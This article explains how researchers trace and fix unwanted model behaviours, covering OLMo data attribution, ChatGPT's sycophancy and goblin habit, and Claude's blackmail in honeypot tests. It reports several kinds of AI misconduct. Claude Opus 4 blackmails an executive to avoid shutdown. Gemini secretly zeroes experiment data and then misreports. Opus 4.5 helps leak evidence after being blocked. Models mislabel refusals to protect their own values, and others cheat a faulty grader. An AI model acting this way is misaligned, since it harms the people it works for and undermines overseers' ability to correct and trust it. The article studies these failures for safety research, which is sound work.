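Influence functions found more of the risky examples than activation differences did, but left about twice as many harmful answers. Ranking the two methods only by the number of risky examples they found would therefore put them in the wrong order.

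Rosser and Lee then tried to remove ordinary habits from a small training run of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. One was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest did not make such phrases less frequent in the model's responses. For most habits, removing the chosen examples worked no better than removing random ones. Several of the habits also appeared in a model trained only on coding problems.

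Their best guess is that OLMo 3 had already learned these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that learning to act as an assistant brought them out. In that case, no filtering of the later data could remove them. Refusal was the main exception. It did not increase after training on coding problems alone, and filtering reduced it. This fits the OLMo 2 result, where the behaviour also depended on examples of refusing and complying. (To save money, Rosser and Lee used 1% of the normal data and trained only a small set of added weights, so a full training run might respond differently.)

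Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They give three reasons. The first is errors in approximating H⁻¹. The second is that the formula assumes the model's weights have settled, but fine-tuning may stop before they do. The third, which applies even if the calculation is perfect, is that a change in a model's weights does not always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

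### Rewriting the influential examples

An influence score predicts the effect of giving a training example slightly more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing what the examples teach might be more useful than changing their weight. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, then kept the prompts and replaced the responses. They wanted four models to admit more often that a question has no known answer. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked consistently, and better than rewriting random examples.

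They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the results for the examples that, according to the influence scores, most supported refusal. Higher is better in both columns.

| Change to the data | Harmful requests disguised to avoid refusal | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Chosen examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.472 |
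| Chosen examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Deleting examples that supposedly supported refusal barely changed the first score, although the influence estimates had predicted a clear drop. Rewriting them raised it, so the estimates had found examples that affected the behaviour, even though they were wrong about the effect of deletion. But rewriting also made the model refuse many reasonable questions, which halved its score on harmless requests. A safety team that looked only at the first score would have missed this and released the model.

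Switching labels in preference data is a similar change, because it also keeps the prompt and reverses what the model learns from it. It needs no new text, since the pair already contains the refusal. But it cannot teach the model a better answer than the two in the pair.

### Recording the source during training

Another approach is to build the tracing into the model. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained models to add the right tag to a response whenever a developer put a special marker before the prompt. The tags were right about 96% of the time on new questions. A small separate classifier was right about 98% of the time, but the developer has to run it as an extra step.

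The tags identify whole datasets, so they would not have been enough for OLMo 2, where good and bad pairs were in the same collection. Tagging the 20 source models might have pointed to InternLM. But a tag shows only which source a response resembles. Showing that the source caused the response would still require retraining without it.

All these methods start from a behaviour somebody has already noticed. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unknown behaviours by comparing random prompts with random training pairs and grouping those with similar patterns. The groups included longer replies to greetings, more bold text and compliance with harmful requests. In their paper, they credit this method with revealing the formatting problem, but Goodfire explains that the researchers first noticed it while reading user prompts, and does not claim that grouping alone would have found it.

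Goodfire later tried to predict such effects before DPO begins. Its *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026 to promote a product based on the method, reports that the predictions closely matched what models learned (R² = 0.9). In about 260,000 preference pairs from OLMo 3, Goodfire found examples that rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction. Ai2 (2026) confirms that the preferred responses in these examples encouraged compliance, and says that its published checkpoints let Goodfire measure the effect of each change. Goodfire reports that correcting the data removed the loss of safety and kept the gains in ability. The analysis also predicted that the model would invent more web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, but changing the data only partly fixed this problem.

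## ChatGPT's flattery and goblins: correcting a reward signal

Researchers could look up and relabel the preference pairs from which OLMo 2 learned to comply with harmful requests. Chatbots also learn from reward signals, which are scores for the responses they write during training. If a signal rewards the wrong quality, the fault is in the scoring rule, not in any particular example.

OpenAI had two such failures with ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Starting with GPT-5.1, released that November, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. This habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI published much more about its cause than about the cause of the flattery.

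### How several rewards become one

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. A simple way to combine them is a weighted sum:

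total reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user asks ChatGPT about their plan to spend their savings on a café. In one reply, ChatGPT points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings. In another, it calls the plan brave and inspired. On the main signal, for accuracy and helpfulness, the candid reply scores 8 and the flattering reply scores 6. On a second signal, based on whether users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the candid reply scores 4 and the flattering reply scores 9.

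| Total reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Main signal + 0.3 × thumbs | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 × main signal | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 × main signal + 0.3 × thumbs | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Adding the thumbs signal alone or reducing the weight of the main signal alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so a developer who tested each change separately would have approved both. Making both changes puts the flattering reply ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

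OpenAI thinks something like this happened with its April update, which combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

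OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Training several versions of the update, each with one change left out, would show how much each change contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a comparison.

The thumbs signal was useful to a degree, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' approval is a poor guide when the right answer is unwelcome. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a café owner who gave flattering advice a thumbs-up is unlikely to change that rating after running out of money a year later.

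### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update even though some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their doubts.

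The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It used people who were new to the model, but one of its measures was not independent of the training. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had just trained the model to attract thumbs-up. Those would have increased whether the replies had become more useful or merely more flattering.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when A/B results are good. The second promise is probably more important, because the next problem may be one that nobody has a test for.

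### Changing the prompt and restoring the old model

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling GPT-4o back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

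A new system prompt is quick to install, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit is still there. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests. The training raised acceptance from 0% to 100%, and a system prompt telling the model to refuse then cut it to 26.2%.

A rollback replaces the model's weights with a saved copy of the old ones. It removes everything the update taught the model, with no risk that further training will cause new problems. But it also discards the update's improvements, and it cannot fix a fault the older version already had. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version it restored. Making the model itself less sycophantic than it was before the update would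 require retraining.

### Giving flattery a cost

OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the café example, suppose the candid reply scores 1 for sycophancy and the flattering one 9. Subtracting a tenth of this score from the totals in the last row of the table gives 6.7 and 6.0, so the candid reply again has the higher total.

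On a fixed set of test conversations, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the fast version were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called the A/B results preliminary.

This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure. But the company trained the model to lower a sycophancy score, then reported a sycophancy score without making clear how much the two scoring methods differed. If both methods missed the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to flatter in ways neither would detect. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this worry, arguing that making obvious sycophancy subtler is an improvement in the short term but could make it more dangerous later. In the same post, Zvi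 wrote that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great", although this was a user's opinion and not a test.

A counterfactual test could check for subtler flattery. A tester would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. A more favorable verdict on the user's plan would reveal flattery even if each reply sounded reasonable.

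It is hard to tell from OpenAI's later reports whether the improvement lasted. The safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy test, and neither does *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT models released that August. Both instead report a measure of emotional reliance, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 96.1% of replies from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two results comparable. These figures don't measure sycophancy, because a reply can praise a hopeless café without encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot.

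### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

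The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 66.7% of all goblin mentions but only 2.5% of responses. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
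|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The Nerdy system prompt instructed ChatGPT to be a playful mentor who uses language to undercut pretension, which explains some of the whimsy. But mentions of goblins had been increasing from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

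OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they checked whether responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than those that didn't. Comparing responses to the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, naturally call for goblins. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

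That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much extra reward a response earned for mentioning a goblin. The comparison also can't separate the word's effect from that of the surrounding style, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the response again would have isolated the word's effect. OpenAI doesn't report running this test, but it didn't need to in order to see that the signal was encouraging the habit.

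(Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators. OpenAI's post mentions only a reward signal, without explaining who or what produced the scores.)

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 10% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

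The same weights produce every personality, and the personality prompt is only part of the input. A model that mentioned goblins only in the Nerdy personality would have earned the same reward as one that mentioned them everywhere, just as running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in CoinRun. This reward therefore did not discourage the model from mentioning goblins in other personalities.

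The figures from actual use fit this account less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold in Nerdy but only 64% in Default, rather than by similar proportions. Other stages of training may have suppressed the habit in Default, or the two comparisons may cover different periods. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of spread by training small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and testing them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. A Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. With a training prompt called Playful Mentor, the habit hardly spread, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points lower under the other prompts.

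Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their usual state. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

This result depended heavily on training history, so it may not mean that goblins should have stayed confined to the Nerdy personality, even though Nerdy's prompt also describes a playful mentor. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt and then trained it again under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, and by GPT-5.4 the default personality may already have mentioned goblins often enough for the habit to spread easily. These experiments used much smaller models trained on example responses rather than with rewards, so they don't establish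 what happened at OpenAI.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to contain a habit. They added a penalty for changing how the model responds without a system prompt:

loss = task loss + difference between the old and new models' response probabilities, measured without a system prompt

The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training under the "helpful assistant" prompt.

| Model | Penalty | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
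|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

A similar penalty worked in reinforcement learning, on programming tasks with a faulty grader that the model could cheat. The penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% of responses, depending on the system prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. The researchers didn't have to specify the cheat.

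This looks promising for a developer who wants a playful personality without changing the others. But the penalty preserves whatever the old model did, so if the old model's default personality already talked about goblins too much, the new model's would too.

### Training on the model's own responses

Developers often save a model's responses and use them as examples for later training. This can turn a small preference into a persistent habit.

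Suppose that one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and that the reward makes such a response three times as likely as any other to enter the next model's training data. If each new model reproduces the mix of responses in its data, the odds triple every round, from 1:999 to 3:999, then 9:999 and 27:999. After three rounds, 2.6% of responses mention a goblin.

Removing the reward at this point would stop the growth, but the next model, trained on the saved responses, would still mention goblins 2.6% of the time. Filtering out 90% of the goblin examples would lower this to 0.27%, still nearly three times the original rate. The developer therefore has to correct both the reward and the saved data.

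OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A word search was enough to find them, without the attribution methods that researchers used on OLMo 2, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the habit. Measuring that would require retraining the model without them, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

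### The corrections and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then fell, which OpenAI attributes to Nerdy's retirement. If all of Nerdy's users had switched to the other personalities and seen goblins at the average rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model.

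GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had already picked up the habit of mentioning goblins by the time OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where the habit was most visible. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who like the goblins. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have helped much, since that model had the same habit,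 and would have given up the new model's other improvements.

There seem to be no public figures on how often a model trained after the correction mentions goblins. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the one described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but its post on the goblins predates them and has no follow-up measurements. A proper check would give old and new models the same prompts, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. It would also leave out any instruction against mentioning creatures, because a low count might otherwise only show that the instruction works.

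### What a word filter misses and wrongly removes

OpenAI searched for other tics and added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to its list of suspicious words. It also considered "frog", but most uses turned out to be legitimate. Judging whether the word belonged in a response required looking at the context.

A filter that deletes every example containing a listed word would also remove good answers, such as advice about internet trolls or an explanation that raccoons are probably tipping over somebody's bins. Keeping examples where the user mentions the creature first would save some of these answers, but not the one about the bins, because the user may not know that raccoons are to blame.

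The filter can also miss the habit when it appears in other words. Mother Jones quotes one user's example, "Tragic little digital swamp creature", which contains none of the six creatures named in the Codex instruction. If the reward had stayed in place, training might have replaced goblins with imps, much as the delivery robot replaced pedestrians with footsteps.

A preference can even pass through text that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's preference between two animals, such as elephants and tigers, could reach another model through the scores it gave that model's responses. This happened even in setups where the responses were numbers, so a search for animal words would not have caught it. The part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in scores, and removing it stopped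 the transfer in both setups where the researchers tried this. The effect was fragile, and in one setup it disappeared when they reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference. The result is still a reason to remove a faulty reward even when a filter seems to have cleaned the data.

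## Claude's blackmail in tests: retraining an agent and checking unfamiliar situations

Blackmail is harder to measure than ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which OpenAI could count by searching for the word. A model needs a motive and an opportunity before it can attempt blackmail, so Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote fictional scenarios that supplied both. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of an invented company called Summit Bridge. An executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down, and the emails show that he is having an affair.

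Claude acted as an agent in these tests, so it could send emails itself instead of only answering questions. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its attempts to correct the behaviour, Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Other tests gave Claude models a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

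*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the same work, includes some of the models' reasoning. In one run, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, but that a shutdown would permanently end its work towards the goal. It gave the goal more weight than the harm to Johnson, even though that harm should have ruled the plan out.

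Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but the significance of that score depends on what Anthropic changed to achieve it.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so it may not have taught the model how to behave as an agent. The model would then have fallen back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text from sources such as the internet. To such a model, the honeypot reads like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

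They now think the gap was largely responsible. When they ran a small version of the safety training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off. Training on better examples of ethical conduct reduced it much further, as did training on documents that changed the model's expectations about AIs. Both improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, further training on them should have brought some of it back.

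This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a good correction can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it. The later reinforcement learning also used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it counts against a fault in the safety rewards but can't show whether training on coding or other skills had taught the model to pursue its goals too hard.

Another experiment tested the gap more directly. The researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools to chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. Honeypot scores then improved slightly faster during training. This fits the idea that the model had learned to behave well only in conversations that looked like ordinary chats. But the researchers had also made the system prompts more varied and complex, so the tool descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

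### Changing the AI's name

If safety training had taught good behaviour mainly to a character called Claude, the model should behave worse under another name. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 other, randomly chosen names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under those names than as Claude. This is a counterfactual test, since an AI's name does not affect whether sabotage is acceptable.

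The rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. An unfamiliar name may also have made the scenario look more like fiction.

Press reports gave a simpler explanation. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) attributed the behaviour to fictional stories online. Anthropic encouraged this explanation, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

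Fiction plays a smaller part in the technical account. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, but those expectations mattered because the safety training hadn't replaced them. They didn't test the stories' effect by removing them from the pretraining data and training again, the method researchers used to confirm the source of OLMo 2's harmful responses. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs helped, but that doesn't prove that stories about evil ones caused the blackmail.

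### Good conduct with and without reasons

The obvious correction was to train the model on examples of good conduct in similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, totalling about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). Retraining Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

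The reasoning in those transcripts may have been the problem. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats is competing with another system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it. The AI declines, but most of its response is about the contest and its own goals. A model trained on this could learn to refuse sabotage in that contest without learning why sabotage is wrong.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to admit uncertainty, act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the retrained model learned to respond that way without being told to. The new responses discussed ethics at greater length, and misconduct fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data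 doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also placed an instruction to be ruthless before good responses during training, which reduced misconduct more than training without the instruction. This may be because the model had to learn to behave well even when its instructions encouraged the opposite.

The "reasons" in all these examples are explanations that a user could read. The researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning, so the results don't show whether that reasoning changed in the same way.

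### Giving advice instead of acting

In the most efficient dataset, which contained no honeypots, each example shows a user who faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid, where staff must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the staff can, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It suggests automating only small, reversible measures, and points out that the rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers.

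Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots with ethical reasons. The table lists these results separately from those of an experiment with documents, which used a different starting model and a different test.

| Model and test | Added training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, average of three honeypots | None | 22% |
| | Good conduct, 30 million tokens | 15% |
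| | Good conduct with reasons, 30 million tokens | 3% |
| | Good conduct with reasons, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| | Advice, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| | Advice without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Pretrained model with ordinary chat training, blackmail only | None | 65% |
| | Documents and stories | 19% |

(Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice reduced misconduct to zero, but they also describe the final rewriting as a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies about 1%.)

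Most of the improvement came from rewriting the answers. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to match it more closely. Without this step, the advice reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

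Training on the advice also gave better results than training on either honeypot dataset on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. This is the best evidence that it corrected more than the model's behaviour on the three tests. The advice conversations looked nothing like the tests, but they weren't completely independent of the problem. The process that generated them began with a description of the behaviour the researchers were worried about, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests.

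### Training on documents about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues tested another correction, aimed at the expectations left by pretraining. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on documents written by Claude. Some resembled blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. They then gave a short course of ordinary chat training to this model and to a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents.

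Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because the comparison model had very little safety training and because the 65% covers only the blackmail test. The remaining 19% is therefore a much better result than the 19% in the advice experiment.

Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. The researchers don't know whether those themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

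After the training, models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggested that the correction was incomplete. The difference remained in Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model that can describe Claude's values without treating them as its own could still make the error that the name test exposed.

### When the training resembles the test

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But much of the underlying problem remained, because in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

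Training that resembles the test also makes the test less useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a correction is equally likely to be broad or narrow, and that a broadly corrected model would pass the honeypot test 95% of the time. If the training looked nothing like the test, a narrowly corrected model would pass only 20% of the time, so a pass would raise the probability of a broad correction from 50% to 83%. If the training looked like the test, a narrowly corrected model would also pass 95% of the time, and a pass would leave the probability at 50%.

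Haiku 4.5's perfect score is therefore weak evidence, even though Anthropic's run of perfect scores begins with it.

A test can also become less useful without anyone deliberately training on it. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, so pretraining data that includes later internet text may describe it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the publication.

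A model may also recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test and behave better because of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This is the clearest case here of a corrected behaviour returning when conditions changed, even though the scenario stayed the same. Altering a model's internal activity could affect its decisions in other ways, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail 7% of the people it worked for.

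### Whether the correction survives further training

Finished models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, which could undo an earlier correction. To check, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training. The other three had also read the documents about the constitution, and two of these had then trained on carefully written answers, either about avoiding harm or about Claude's values. All four then received the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

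This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, because they expected those to reduce misconduct most. Months of training on coding tasks with a faulty reward would be a harder test, particularly because ChatGPT's goblins spread well beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

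Anthropic used the new methods in the full-scale training of every model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and the blackmail rate was still zero at the end. But those models also had other improvements to their data and rewards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the documents and advice contributed.

### New scenarios in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in situations that nobody had used for training. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran models from six companies in them and revised the scenarios that produced interesting results. In one, an AI company plans an experiment to which the agent has objected. In another, the founder of a failing start-up wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, the agent has evidence that its company has published a misleading safety result.

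The first three columns of figures show how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misconduct. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which models judged other models' behaviour.

| Model | Openly interfered with the experiment | Altered financial records | Leaked confidential information | Gave a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
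| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |

No Claude model secretly interfered with the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone to plan.

These results show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still engage in other kinds of misconduct. They don't show that an old behaviour returned, because nobody had measured Claude 4 in the same scenarios. The counts are also too small to rank the models, since a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Lynch and colleagues tuned the scenarios against particular models, which may have raised those models' rates.

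The counts can also miss misconduct. In one run of the third scenario, after the system blocked its attempt to email outside auditors, Opus 4.5 gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, listed the ways she could get it out and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. The "leaked" column excludes information that a human sends with a model's help, so a repeat of this behaviour would not have counted.

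The result in the last column is the most similar to the errors in earlier cases, because a single irrelevant variable changed the decision. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They asked other models whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". They told these models in the prompt that Anthropic would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in such cases.

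Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the researchers changed one sentence so that the "compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage behaviour, its error rate fell to 3.3%. How a label will be used has no bearing on whether it is true, so the model gave the intended use far too much weight. Models from other companies made far fewer errors of this kind, but the transcripts were about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

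A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, from 85.6% to 6.7%. But 75.6% of its answers then contained no usable label, mostly because it refused to give one. Opus 4.8 gave the right label in 92.2% of cases under the same definition. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an explicit option to decline, Claude models mostly took it, though some still gave wrong labels in up to 26.7% of cases.

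Errors like these could undermine the corrections. Developers increasingly use models to label training data and check other models' behaviour. If a model used this way shares the bias of the model it is checking, its labels could reinforce the behaviour the developer is trying to remove.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data before they found one that worked well. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this kind of search. They assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and social bias. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes retraining a small open model and saw the model's score before trying again. The agents could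 not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Social bias here meant that a person's demographic group influenced what the model wrote. Some tests compared how reference letters and professional biographies described men and women, and another looked for racial stereotypes. The final check used a different kind of writing, scenes with two people in a new set of occupations.

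The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

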